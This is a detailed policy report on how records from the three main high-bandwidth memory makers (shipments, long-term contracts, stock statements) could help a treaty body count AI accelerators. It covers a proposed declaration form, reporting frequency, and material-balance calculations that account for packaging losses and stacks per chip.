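# Using memory makers' shipment and customer records to monitor an AI compute treaty

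## Why memory sales might reveal how many AI chips exist

An AI compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train AI systems. No such treaty is in force. To enforce one, an international organisation (the treaty body) would need to know roughly how many AI accelerators exist and who holds them. Accelerators are processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Most leading accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only three companies make HBM at a competitive scale: SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and Micron Technology of the United States. Each has to track what it ships and to which customer. The treaty body, if it had access to those records, might be able to estimate the number of accelerators from the memory that went into them, instead of searching data centres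 one at a time.

### How memory gets into an accelerator

Most computers keep their working data in DRAM, a kind of memory chip that usually sits on a circuit board some distance from the processor. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and links them with through-silicon vias, the vertical connections described in TechTarget's *What is high-bandwidth memory (HBM)?*. Memory makers ship HBM as finished stacks, so a treaty body would also count stacks. SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013, and AMD put HBM into graphics processors two years later, well before the boom in AI data centres.

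Accelerators need HBM because they calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. When a language model generates text, the accelerator reads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from memory roughly once for each new word or fragment of a word, so memory speed limits how fast the text can be generated. The trade site Forkast expects HBM4, the generation that entered production in 2026, to deliver about 2 terabytes a second per stack, or 16 terabytes a second across eight stacks. At that speed, reading 160 gigabytes of weights once takes a hundredth of a second, which caps a single stream of text at about 100 fragments a second, however fast the processor is. Memory a tenth as fast would lower the cap to about 10 fragments a second.

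Memory stacks and processor dies are made in different factories and brought together at a packaging site. There the packaging company mounts them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, to make one accelerator package. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes the processor dies for the leading US designs and also does most of this packaging, using a process it calls CoWoS. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections for a modern accelerator, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Until it is packaged, a stack is a separate product with a seller, a buyer and a delivery address. The memory maker has no further dealings with it once it is part of an accelerator.

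One reason to track memory, even though there are three memory makers and only one TSMC, is that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes almost exclusively into AI products. Phone and PC chips are made on the same advanced logic wafers as accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US accelerator designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11 percent of those wafers in 2024 and 2025. Some reprogrammable chips and specialised processors also carry HBM, so a stack is strong evidence of an accelerator but not proof. TSMC could also separate accelerator dies from phone dies in its own records. If it opened those records to a treaty body, this argument for memory would be much weaker, and the better argument would be that memory records come from companies other than TSMC.

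### The three makers

Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) report in *High Bandwidth Memory*, a primer for the RAND Corporation, that the complex manufacturing behind HBM happens in a handful of facilities in East Asia. SK hynix and Samsung both make their HBM in South Korea. SK hynix does so mainly at Icheon and Cheongju, and Samsung has large plants at Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong. Micron is an American company, but its HBM has come mostly from Taiwan and Japan, and it has been building a plant in Singapore to package HBM.

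The market research firm Counterpoint Research publishes estimates of each maker's share of HBM, most recently for the second quarter of 2026. Shares of the whole DRAM market, shown here from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), are quite different, but readers of the business press can easily confuse the two.

| Maker | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
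|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 21% |

The HBM column for 2026 adds up to 101 percent because of rounding. Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, and a Counterpoint research director expects it to lead the HBM market in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Because shares change this fast, a treaty body could not rely on records from only one or two of the companies. Without Micron, the smallest, it would miss almost a fifth of the market.

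These are shares of revenue, as EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) makes clear, but a treaty body would want numbers of stacks. Prices differ between generations of HBM, so a company with half the revenue may not have shipped half the stacks. Market estimates also change after publication. In August, Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reported Counterpoint's estimate that the Chinese maker CXMT had 7 percent of second-quarter DRAM revenue. By November, Counterpoint's estimate for the same quarter was 10 percent. A revision of that size would be a problem for an inspector, though not for an investor, and is a good reason to want the companies' own records.

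CXMT may eventually become a fourth source of HBM. It held 9 percent of the DRAM market in the third quarter, and Counterpoint's analysts are watching how much of its new capacity it devotes to HBM.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is a running count of accelerators and their computing power, by owner and location. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a full draft treaty that depends on compute accounting. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

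The draft enforces those limits through hardware. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100, an accelerator from 2022, is the draft's unit of computing power. A cluster also falls under the rule if its accelerators hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Each party would submit a register of such clusters within 120 days, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days.

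The count would have to be very accurate, because a small number of undeclared chips could be enough to break the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. On the same assumptions, and if the chips worked together just as efficiently, 1,000 undeclared H100s would reach the banned level in under 12 days. The draft's commentary therefore treats the absolute number of unmonitored chips as the danger, whatever fraction of the world's stock they make up. Any method that works from totals would have difficulty being this accurate, because an error of 1 percent in a stock of 20 million accelerators is 200,000 accelerators.

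Public information does much worse than 1 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows how much open sources reveal, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million accelerators worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, which left 3.36 million with other owners, some of them unknown and some smaller companies that it could name. Physical location is harder to trace than ownership. Epoch AI identified the facilities that house about 15 percent of the total, or some 3 million accelerators, although it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

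Memory makers' records could improve estimates of the total number of AI accelerators, though they would not directly show who owns them. A memory maker knows which company bought its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and where it sent them, but it ordinarily has no need to know which data centre received the finished accelerator. If a treaty body had a firm figure for the number of accelerators that the world's HBM could have gone into, it could subtract the number that owners had declared to get the number still to find.

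Unlike inspectors, records also cover the past. An inspector posted to a packaging site can count only the accelerators that leave after the posting begins, and by then millions are already in use. If memory makers have kept their old shipment records, these could help reconstruct how many accelerators the industry built before the treaty. Both points are inferences from how the supply chain works, since nobody has yet tried this.

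### What existing proposals say about memory

The treaty literature mostly discusses memory makers as places to station monitors. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication to installation, including the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. In their notes, they suggest that a good start might be to monitor HBM production, logic dies, the later steps, and key inputs such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. AI chip production would have to stop wherever monitoring was not feasible.

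The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. Elsewhere, it mentions sales records that a government could obtain from chip distributors when looking for accelerators on its own territory. It does not explain how to convert a memory maker's shipments into a number of accelerators, and no published scheme appears to do so.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, rely on the supply chain even more heavily. They divide treaty enforcement into three problems: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They propose solving the second by tracking each new chip from fabrication to installation, which they argue is practical because so few companies are involved. TSMC dominates packaging and fabricates almost all advanced logic, three firms make HBM, and the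 Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They write that governments could, in the worst case, halt production altogether.

This argument shows that a treaty body would have few companies to monitor, but not that it would be given access to their records. The paper assesses only technical feasibility and expressly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Those frictions may be the larger part of the problem for memory records, which contain prices and customers' plans that the companies' rivals would like to see. The paper also compares eight treaty proposals measure by measure. Six include some form of tracking for chip production, but the comparison has no separate entry for memory.

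TSMC's packaging and part of Micron's HBM production are in Taiwan, but China does not recognise Taiwan's government. Neither Washington nor Beijing could settle this difficulty alone. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

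The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 20 November President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start.

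### A count, a check or an alarm

How good the records need to be depends on what a treaty body wants from them. In the most ambitious plan, memory would be the main way to count accelerators. The treaty body would divide the total number of stacks shipped by the number in each accelerator. The count would be wrong if stacks broke during packaging, stayed in a warehouse or went into other products. It would also be wrong if the treaty body had the wrong figure for the memory in each model, which changes quickly. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, and its later B300 carries 288. A count that was right to within a few percent would still show how fast the world's stock was growing, but it could not rule out a hidden cluster of a thousand accelerators.

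Memory records could more plausibly serve as a check on a count made some other way than as the main count. Suppose an accelerator designer declares a million accelerators with eight stacks each, but the memory makers' records show nine million stacks delivered for its products. The extra million stacks could supply 125,000 accelerators. Breakage and unused stock might account for them, but the treaty body would know what to ask about and whom to ask. TSMC's records would probably make the better main count, because they cover the processor dies and finished packages. The memory records would add a figure that neither TSMC nor the designer controls, so a designer that wanted to hide accelerators would need a memory maker, usually a foreign company with its own auditors, to falsify matching records.

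The treaty body could use the records as an alarm without estimating a total. It would look for unusual transactions, such as a buyer that has declared no accelerators, a delivery to an address that is not a known packaging site, or a customer whose orders double while its declared output stays flat. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers consumed nearly all the HBM supply in the second half of 2025, so a large new buyer would be conspicuous. The makers are also effectively sold out, so anyone who diverted a large batch of stacks would probably leave another customer short. The treaty body might also learn of a new buyer before the first delivery from long-term agreements, which commit a maker to supply and a customer to buy over several years.

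Small purchases spread over several ordinary-looking customers might never set off an alarm. The alarm could also come too late if memory makers reported only once a quarter, because the stacks could be inside finished accelerators before anyone at the treaty body had read the entry.

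## What the records contain and which of them to declare

By the time a stack of HBM reaches a packaging site, several companies and usually one or two customs offices have records of it. Some records show that the stack exists, others show that someone ordered or paid for it, and only a few show where it went. A treaty body would have to choose among these records because it could not read them all, and the memory makers would not willingly hand them all over.

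### One batch, from approval to payment

Suppose a Korean memory maker sells 9,600 stacks of HBM4 to an American accelerator designer and ships them to a packaging site in Taiwan. That is enough for 1,200 accelerators with eight stacks each. Memory makers do not publish their order books or shipping papers, but their filings describe some of the steps in a sale. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share sale, gives the fullest account, covering customer testing, allocation, pricing and credit. The lot, shipping and invoice records in this table are inferred from how manufacturers ordinarily sell components.

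| Step | Main document | Who holds it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Test results, approval notice | Memory maker, accelerator designer | The stack works with a particular processor |
| Contract | Long-term agreement | Memory maker, customer | Both sides have committed to trade |
| Allocation | Customer forecast, supply plan | Mostly the memory maker | What the customer wanted and what the maker meant to supply |
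| Purchase order | Order and confirmation | Memory maker, buyer | The buyer asked for this quantity |
| Production lot | Factory and test records | Memory maker, any subcontractor | The stacks exist and passed their tests |
| Shipment | Packing list, waybill, customs entry, delivery receipt | Memory maker, carrier, customs, packaging site | The batch left one address and reached another |
| Invoice | Invoice | Selling subsidiary, buyer | The seller billed for a stated quantity |
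| Payment | Bank record | Memory maker, buyer, banks | Money changed hands |

Before buying a memory product in volume, a customer tests and approves it in a process called qualification. The maker sends samples, and the customer checks that they run reliably with its processor. A treaty body could use qualification records to learn early who might become a large buyer. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), Micron had delivered HBM4 samples to several key customers by the end of August 2025. The following June, Micron (2026) reported that it was shipping in high volume for its lead customer's platform and had sent qualification samples to multiple end-customers. Anyone with access to the records would probably have known the customers' names months before the large deliveries, but not the quantities.

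Declarations need to cover samples as well as commercial sales. Micron's HBM4 samples hold 36 gigabytes each, so 36 of them exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, though their recipient would still need processors and a packaging site to use them.

Memory makers keep allocation records because they cannot meet demand. SK hynix has had to divide its output among customers, products and markets. It also receives non-binding forecasts from its customers, which it uses to plan its purchases of materials. A forecast is close to a customer's own statement of how many accelerators it hopes to build, but it is easy to inflate. SK hynix warns investors that customers who expect a shortage may order ahead of their needs, then cancel or delay once they have too much stock. A treaty body could use forecasts and orders to decide what to ask about, but it should not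 use them to count accelerators.

A production lot is a group of wafers or finished units that a factory processes together and tracks under one number. Lot records are the best evidence of how many stacks a maker produced, and they exist whether or not anyone buys the stacks. They do not show where the stacks went. They may also be split between companies, since Micron uses subcontractors for some manufacturing steps, or between countries. SK hynix expects to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028. If it sends memory there from Korea for stacking, the waybills will look like exports to America even though no sale has taken place.

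Shipping papers are the most useful records in the supply chain for counting deliveries. The maker, the carrier, customs authorities and the recipient each hold their own version, so a false entry would have to match documents the maker does not control. A treaty body could compare the shipping papers with the packaging site's receipts.

Invoices can count the same stacks twice, because SK hynix sells abroad mainly through subsidiaries in the United States, Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere. If the Korean parent first sells the batch to its American subsidiary, which then sells it to the designer, there will be two invoices for the same 9,600 stacks, and adding them up would give 19,200.

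Payment is good evidence that a sale was real, because faking it means moving money through banks. But it doesn't reliably show when the memory was delivered or how much. Some customers now pay deposits years before delivery, and SK hynix sometimes uses factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices to a financial firm. The money for a batch may therefore arrive early or late, or come from a financial firm instead of the customer.

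Credit and warranty records would also be worth having. SK hynix keeps a credit limit for every customer, and its finance chief reviews the largest accounts at least once a year. Small manufacturers and distributors have to pay cash or put up collateral, typically a letter of credit from a bank, so an unfamiliar buyer would leave a file at the memory maker and perhaps another at a bank. The company also gives a warranty of several years, under which it may repair, replace or take back a faulty product, or credit the customer. A replacement stack leaves the factory without a new sale, so a count based on revenue would not include it.

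### The buyer, the delivery address and the owner

In the example, the buyer is in the United States and the delivery address is in Taiwan, but the eventual owner of the accelerators might be a cloud company with data centres in Finland. The memory maker needs the buyer's name to get paid and the address to deliver the goods, but it doesn't need the owner's name. The designer also has good reason not to tell a supplier who its customers are. When the stacks leave Korea, the designer may not yet have sold the accelerators, so there may be no owner to name.

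The company that buys the stacks may also be the one that receives them. A designer may buy the stacks and have them sent to the packaging site, or the packaging company may buy them on the designer's instructions. The invoice would then name only the packaging company, which might work for many designers, so a treaty body would also need to know whose accelerators the stacks were for.

Memory makers can often tell which accelerator their HBM is for, and this should get easier. With standard HBM, the maker knows which customer qualified the product and usually which processor it was for. SK hynix is also developing custom HBM, in which the bottom die of the stack takes over some functions of the customer's processor. Such a stack is specific to one customer's design, so the product number alone could identify the accelerator family.

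The gap is smaller for companies that design accelerators for their own data centres, as Google and Amazon do. The company that buys the memory may then also be the first owner of the accelerators, although it may rent them out or sell some. The memory maker would still not know which building they were in.

Makers know less about memory sold through distributors. A distributor holds stock from several makers and resells it, so the maker may not know the user or the final address. SK hynix still uses distributors for some customers but relies on them much less than it used to. Distributors are probably rare for HBM, because the customer has to test the product with its own processor before buying. A distributor listed as an HBM buyer would be a reason to look more closely.

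Export controls give the makers one reason to look beyond the buyer. In 2020 the United States barred companies from supplying items made using certain American technology, without a licence, to Huawei or for use in any Huawei product. SK hynix suspended sales to Huawei and its listed affiliates that September. To obey such a rule, a maker has to ask some customers what their product is for, so its compliance department may hold answers that its sales department never needed. However, the maker may have no way to check them.

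### Long-term agreements

In 2026 all three makers began reporting multi-year contracts large enough to interest a treaty body. The table combines SK hynix figures from The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026) with The Korea Herald's July reporting on all three companies.

| Maker | Date of figures | Agreements | Share of business covered | Typical length |
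|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | October 2026 | 14 major customers | Over 50% of total production capacity for 2027 and 2028 | Five years |
| Samsung | July 2026 | 5 data-centre customers signed, 5 other AI-related customers close to signing | 60–70% of memory capacity planned | Five years, reviewed annually |
| Micron | June 2026 | 16 agreements | At least half of revenue eventually, counting pending contracts | Several years |

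The number of contracts is growing quickly. The Korea Herald's *Five-year supply deals, sustained Big Tech spending underpin W40tr-plus investment plan* reports that SK hynix had 10 customers under such agreements in July. By late October it had 14, and had sold all its HBM and ordinary DRAM until 2029. Samsung and its customers can add a year to a contract at each yearly review, so a contract could continue indefinitely, with about five years remaining after each extension.

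The shares in the table are not specific to HBM. SK hynix and Samsung report fractions of total memory capacity, and Micron's figure refers to revenue. All three also make ordinary DRAM and flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Micron's 16 agreements cover data centres, consumer devices and vehicles, and it has since signed supply deals with Ford, General Motors and the car-parts maker Hyundai Mobis. A treaty body therefore could not assume that a company with a supply contract buys HBM for accelerators.

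Cloud companies are harder to classify. One may be buying ordinary server memory, another HBM for accelerators of its own design, and a third both. A cloud company that buys its accelerators from Nvidia will have a lot of HBM in its data centres without buying any from a memory maker, because Nvidia contracts for the HBM. A list of contract partners can also miss buyers. By SK hynix's figure, these agreements may leave almost half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 uncovered, and that capacity may include some HBM.

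The sums of money are also hard to convert into numbers of stacks, because a larger total could mean more stacks, higher prices or a longer contract. Micron's customers raised their financial commitments under long-term agreements from $22 billion in June 2026 to $32 billion by the end of September, mostly as cash deposits. Micron's contracted future revenue rose from about $100 billion to about $150 billion over the same period, according to Denar.mk's *Прогнозата на „Micron“ за приходите генерирани од „AI“ значително ги надмина очекувањата*. These totals include other kinds of memory, and prices can change during a contract. Under SK hynix's agreements prices follow the market, while some of Samsung's contracts set a minimum price.

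A treaty body would want the volume schedule from these agreements, meaning how much HBM the maker has promised each customer in each year. The schedule would still be a plan, and deliveries could differ from it. In its July prospectus, SK hynix said that quantities and prices were typically settled at the time of purchase, but weeks later it told investors that its long-term contracts contained volume commitments. Both can be true if a contract sets a minimum or a range and each order fixes the exact amount. The treaty body could use the schedule to estimate roughly how much HBM each customer would receive in 2028, then compare the estimate with actual deliveries.

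### What the companies already publish

SK hynix reports that its largest customer provided 23.9 percent of its revenue in 2025, and that its two largest customers provided 14.8 and 12.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. It does not name these customers. The largest may well be Nvidia, but an inspector could not treat that as established.

The top customer's share of revenue fell from 23.9 to 14.8 percent even though its spending rose, because total revenue grew faster. The largest customer spent an average of about 5.8 trillion won a quarter in 2025 and about 7.8 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026. Higher prices could explain some or all of the increase, and the percentages cover every kind of memory, so the number of stacks could have moved in either direction.

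SK hynix's regional figures are even easier to misread. They put 64.7 percent of first-quarter revenue in the United States and 24.3 percent in China, based on the location of the subsidiary that made the sale. A batch that the American subsidiary sold and the Korean factory sent to Taiwan would count as American. The figures also cover all products, so they do not show that a quarter of the company's HBM went to China. The company's breakdown by product lists only DRAM, flash memory and everything else, and counts HBM as DRAM.

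Micron's reporting is slightly more specific about HBM. Its annual report for the year to August 2025 puts all its HBM in the Cloud Memory Business Unit, which had revenue of $13.52 billion, up from $3.79 billion the year before. The unit also sells ordinary memory to the largest cloud companies, and Micron does not report the two separately. In the quarter to May 2026, when memory prices were rising steeply, the unit's revenue was $13.77 billion, more than in the whole year to August 2025. An outsider could not tell from these figures how many more HBM stacks Micron had shipped.

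Stock figures give even less detail. Micron held $8.57 billion of inventory at the end of May 2026, valued at cost and covering everything from raw materials to finished drives. According to its accounting note in edgar.tools' *Segment and Other Information*, the company does not divide its assets by business unit even in its internal reporting. Micron must know how many HBM stacks its warehouses hold, but a treaty body would have to get that number from stock records, because the finance department's reports on each unit would not contain it.

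Samsung told investors in July how many data-centre customers had signed long-term agreements, but did not name them. This is enough for investors, who mainly want to know whether a company depends too heavily on one buyer. To count accelerators, a treaty body would need quantities by product, buyer and address, and it would have to require the companies to provide them.

### A model declaration

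Nobody appears to have published a declaration form for memory makers. A workable one could have two parts, a list of shipments and a statement of stocks. In the list, each line would describe one product going from one place to another. The batch in the example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Seller | The maker's American sales subsidiary |
| Buyer | Legal name and registration number of the accelerator designer |
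| Delivery address | The packaging site in Taiwan |
| Designer and accelerator | Name of the designer, and the model or an agreed code for it |
| Product | HBM4, 12 dies, 36 gigabytes, with the maker's part number |
| Quantity | 9,600 stacks |
| Production lots | Lot numbers, with the number of stacks from each |
| Dates | Date of dispatch and date of receipt |
| Reason for movement | Sale, sample, replacement, return or transfer between the maker's own sites |
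| References | Order, waybill and invoice numbers |

Most of these fields should already exist somewhere in the maker's systems. The product field needs to give the capacity as well as the generation. Micron has sold HBM3E stacks with eight dies and 24 gigabytes and has supplied samples of HBM4 stacks with 12 dies and 36 gigabytes, so one shipment of 1,000 stacks can hold 50% more memory than another. Recording the reason for each movement keeps transfers and replacements from being mistaken for sales. Listing physical movements, and using invoices only as references, avoids counting a batch twice when it passes through a subsidiary.

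The stock statement would show whether the shipment list was complete. Suppose a maker starts the month with 400,000 finished stacks, 3 million more pass their final test, and customers return 5,000. If it ships 2.9 million and scraps 15,000, it should have 490,000 at the end of the month. A treaty body could send someone to count them. A maker that left a shipment off the list would have to explain the missing stacks or falsify its production figures as well.

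The declaration should probably count production from the final test, with the maker required to keep its earlier factory records for auditors to inspect on site. Counting from the final test is simple and includes only usable stacks, but a dishonest maker could record good stacks as failures and sell them secretly. Counting from the wafers or individual dies would make this harder, but it would also reveal yield, the proportion of output that works, which SK hynix lists among the most important sources of competitive advantage in production. Keeping yield out of the declaration leaves the treaty body more dependent on its audits, but makers might all refuse to complete a declaration that revealed it.

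#### How often to report

Quarterly reports would suit the companies' accountants and match the 90-day limit that Scher and colleagues set for updating their register of chip clusters. But if makers had ten days to file, the treaty body might not learn of a shipment made on the first day of a quarter until about 100 days later. Monthly reports with the same deadline would cut that delay to about 40 days. Daily reports would be faster, but they would contain more mistakes and give the treaty body a nearly live view of the companies' business.

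Monthly reporting looks like the best compromise, with a separate notice before the first shipment to any new buyer or delivery address. Most of these notices would have innocent explanations, such as a packaging company opening a new building. There should be few of them, because qualification takes time and most HBM goes to customers the makers already know well. Every maker should report by calendar month, because their ordinary quarterly figures do not cover the same weeks. Micron's third quarter ended on 28 May 2026, for example, and SK hynix's first on 31 March.

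#### How much detail to ask for

Monthly totals for each buyer would reveal less than records of individual shipments, and they might be enough for a rough estimate of world production. But they would not let an auditor trace a single delivery from the factory to the packaging site. Declaring individual shipments would add a modest amount of paperwork. If the industry built 10 million accelerators a year with eight stacks in each, it would use 80 million stacks. Shipped in batches of 9,600, those would make about 700 shipments a month across all the makers.

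Serial numbers for individual stacks would be better evidence than lot numbers. If inspectors found an undeclared accelerator and could read the serial numbers of its stacks, they might trace them to the original buyer. A modern database could easily hold 80 million numbers a year, but the packaging company would also have to record which stack went into which accelerator, and anyone who stole the list could use it to track the industry's output. Makers could instead declare the lot numbers and keep whatever identifiers they assign to individual stacks, producing them on request. The treaty could require makers that do not number their stacks individually to start, though this would not help trace the millions already in use.

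#### Names, prices and plans

Customers would prefer codes to names, especially for unannounced accelerators. Codes would work for accelerator models as long as the treaty body held the key and every maker used the same code for the same model. They would work less well for buyers, because one of the main reasons to collect the records is to notice new or disguised buyers. The declaration should therefore name the buyer and the designer, and use codes only for the model.

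The declaration should not include prices. They aren't needed to count stacks, and an auditor could use them to match invoices to payments at the company's offices. They are also the figures that competitors and customers would most like to see. SK hynix faces a June 2026 American lawsuit alleging a conspiracy to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM and raise its price, so its lawyers would be wary of any database that held both its prices and its rivals'.

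Each maker should make a separate, yearly declaration of how much HBM it has promised each customer under long-term agreements. The figures would give early warning of new buyers, but they would also reveal customers' plans for years ahead, which makes them more sensitive than a record of last month's deliveries. A range, such as 5 to 10 million stacks in 2028, might be enough, since the customer may change the order anyway. A yearly declaration would also fit Samsung's practice of reviewing its contracts annually.

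The treaty body would also want one declaration covering past years, to help estimate how many accelerators already exist. It should go back at least to 2022, when the H100 appeared. Going back further would cover more of the world's stock, but older accelerators are weaker and their records are more likely to have gaps. The treaty body should accept whatever detail has survived, even if only a yearly total for each buyer, and ask the maker to mark which figures it has reconstructed rather than taken from original documents.

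## Turning memory shipments into a count of accelerators

From the memory makers' shipment lists, a treaty body could learn how many stacks had reached each packaging site. To work out how many accelerators had left it, the treaty body would also need to know how many stacks the site had in stock, how many it lost, and how many go into each accelerator. The calculation is a material balance:

> accelerators made = (opening stock + stacks received − losses − closing stock) ÷ stacks per accelerator

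Suppose a site starts a quarter with 2 million stacks, receives 10 million, loses 300,000 in failed packages and ends with 2.5 million. Then 9.2 million stacks went into finished accelerators. If each accelerator uses eight stacks, the site made 1.15 million accelerators.

### Where each figure comes from

The number of stacks received is the easiest figure to establish, because the memory maker and the packaging site both record each delivery.

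Stock is harder to measure because some stacks are on the packaging site's shelves, some may be in the designer's warehouse, and some are already mounted in unfinished packages. Mounted stacks should stay in the stock figure until the accelerator passes its final test. If the site removed them from stock when it mounted them, the formula would also count accelerators that had been started but not finished.

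The company that owns the stacks may not be the one holding them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip component use explains that Google and Amazon rely on outside partners to manufacture and package their accelerators, so finished chips that have not yet shipped do not appear on their balance sheets. Yet *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that Amazon buys its HBM directly. The stock figures should therefore come from whichever company physically has the stacks, and should name the owner.

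Only the packaging company knows how many stacks it lost. The designer knows how many stacks each accelerator model carries, and an inspector could probably check that number by X-raying or dismantling a few finished units.

The formula gives the number of accelerators made, some of which will have since failed. HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres, according to Patel and colleagues. To keep a running total of working accelerators, the treaty body would have to subtract those that owners had scrapped.

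### Losses in packaging

Stacks can fail before or after the memory maker ships them. Each added layer of DRAM makes a manufacturing failure more likely. In a simplified calculation by Patel and colleagues, if each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, only 92 percent of eight-layer stacks work. The formula does not require this yield because it starts with the number of finished stacks shipped.

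Losses after shipment affect the count, because a failed package usually wastes its memory along with its processor. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages survive in the mature version of TSMC's packaging process, which is used for Nvidia's H100 and H200 and most Google, AMD and Amazon accelerators. It assumes a somewhat lower figure for the newer version used for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

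Suppose a site uses 10 million stacks, its stock of them doesn't change, and each accelerator needs eight. It would make 1.25 million accelerators with no losses, 1,225,000 if it lost 2 percent of the stacks, and 1,187,500 if it lost 5 percent. A treaty body that knew only that losses were between 2 and 5 percent would be uncertain about 300,000 stacks, or 37,500 accelerators. If losses could be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent, Epoch AI's range for the mature process, the uncertainty would grow to 50,000 accelerators.

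These percentages are small, but even if the 37,500 accelerators were no more powerful than H100s, they would be enough for more than 2,300 clusters of 16, the size limit for undeclared clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The packaging company should know its losses much more precisely than outsiders. HBM made up about 60 percent of what the four leading US designers spent on chip components in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a company that scraps packages has a strong financial reason to record every one. The number of stacks lost should also match the number of packages scrapped. If 20,000 eight-stack packages failed, they should account for 160,000 stacks, and the site would have to explain any further losses, such as stacks damaged in handling. An auditor could count the scrapped packages if the treaty required the site to keep them.

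Even if this reduced the uncertainty to 0.1% of the stacks, which would be a very good result for an industrial audit, the count could still be off by 10,000 stacks. That is enough for 1,250 accelerators, or 78 clusters of 16.

### Stacks per accelerator

The number of stacks varies between models, even among those from one designer. This table shows five versions of Nvidia's recent accelerators. The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's announcement of that model (2022). The stack counts and computing power for the H200 and B200 come from *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The B300's memory and computing power come from NVIDIA's description of the chip, and its stack count comes from the hardware site Wccftech. A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations a second.

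| Accelerator | Stacks | Memory | Peak computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SXM version | 5 | 80 GB of HBM3 | 2,000 teraFLOPS (8-bit) |
| H100, PCIe version | 5 | 80 GB of HBM2e | 1,600 teraFLOPS (8-bit) |
| H200 | 6 | 141 GB of HBM3E | 1,979 teraFLOPS (8-bit) |
| B200 | 8 | 192 GB of HBM3E | 4,500 teraFLOPS (8-bit) |
| B300 | 8 | 288 GB of HBM3E | 15,000 teraFLOPS (4-bit) |

The B300's figure is for 4-bit numbers, so it is not directly comparable with the others. All five are "dense" figures, which assume that the processor does every calculation. Nvidia also quotes H100 figures that are twice as high, but these apply only when the processor can skip certain zeros. A treaty would have to choose one number format and require dense figures, or two designers could report very different figures for equally powerful accelerators.

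AMD, Google and Amazon would each have to supply the same information for their own models. IFP reports that AMD's MI325X and Google's TPU v7 use eight-die HBM3E stacks, like the H200 and B200, while Amazon's Trainium3 uses 12-die stacks. But the type of stack does not determine how many an accelerator uses. Huawei's Ascend 910B has only four stacks, according to Epoch AI, so dividing Huawei's stacks by eight would miss half its accelerators.

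A treaty body also could not safely rely on advertised memory capacity. The H200's six stacks should hold 24 gigabytes each, or 144 in total, but Nvidia advertises 141. Dividing the total gigabytes shipped by 141 would overstate the number of H200s by about 2 percent, or 20,000 in a million.

Even the stack count can be ambiguous. The H100's processor has room for six stacks, but NVIDIA lists five for the finished product. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, a launch-time article, says the H100 comes with six stacks of 16 gigabytes, one of them disabled. Six million stacks would make 1 million H100s if the sixth is real memory, or 1.2 million if it is only a spacer. The designer should therefore declare how many stacks it installs in each accelerator, including any that don't work.

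### Why stacks do not measure computing power

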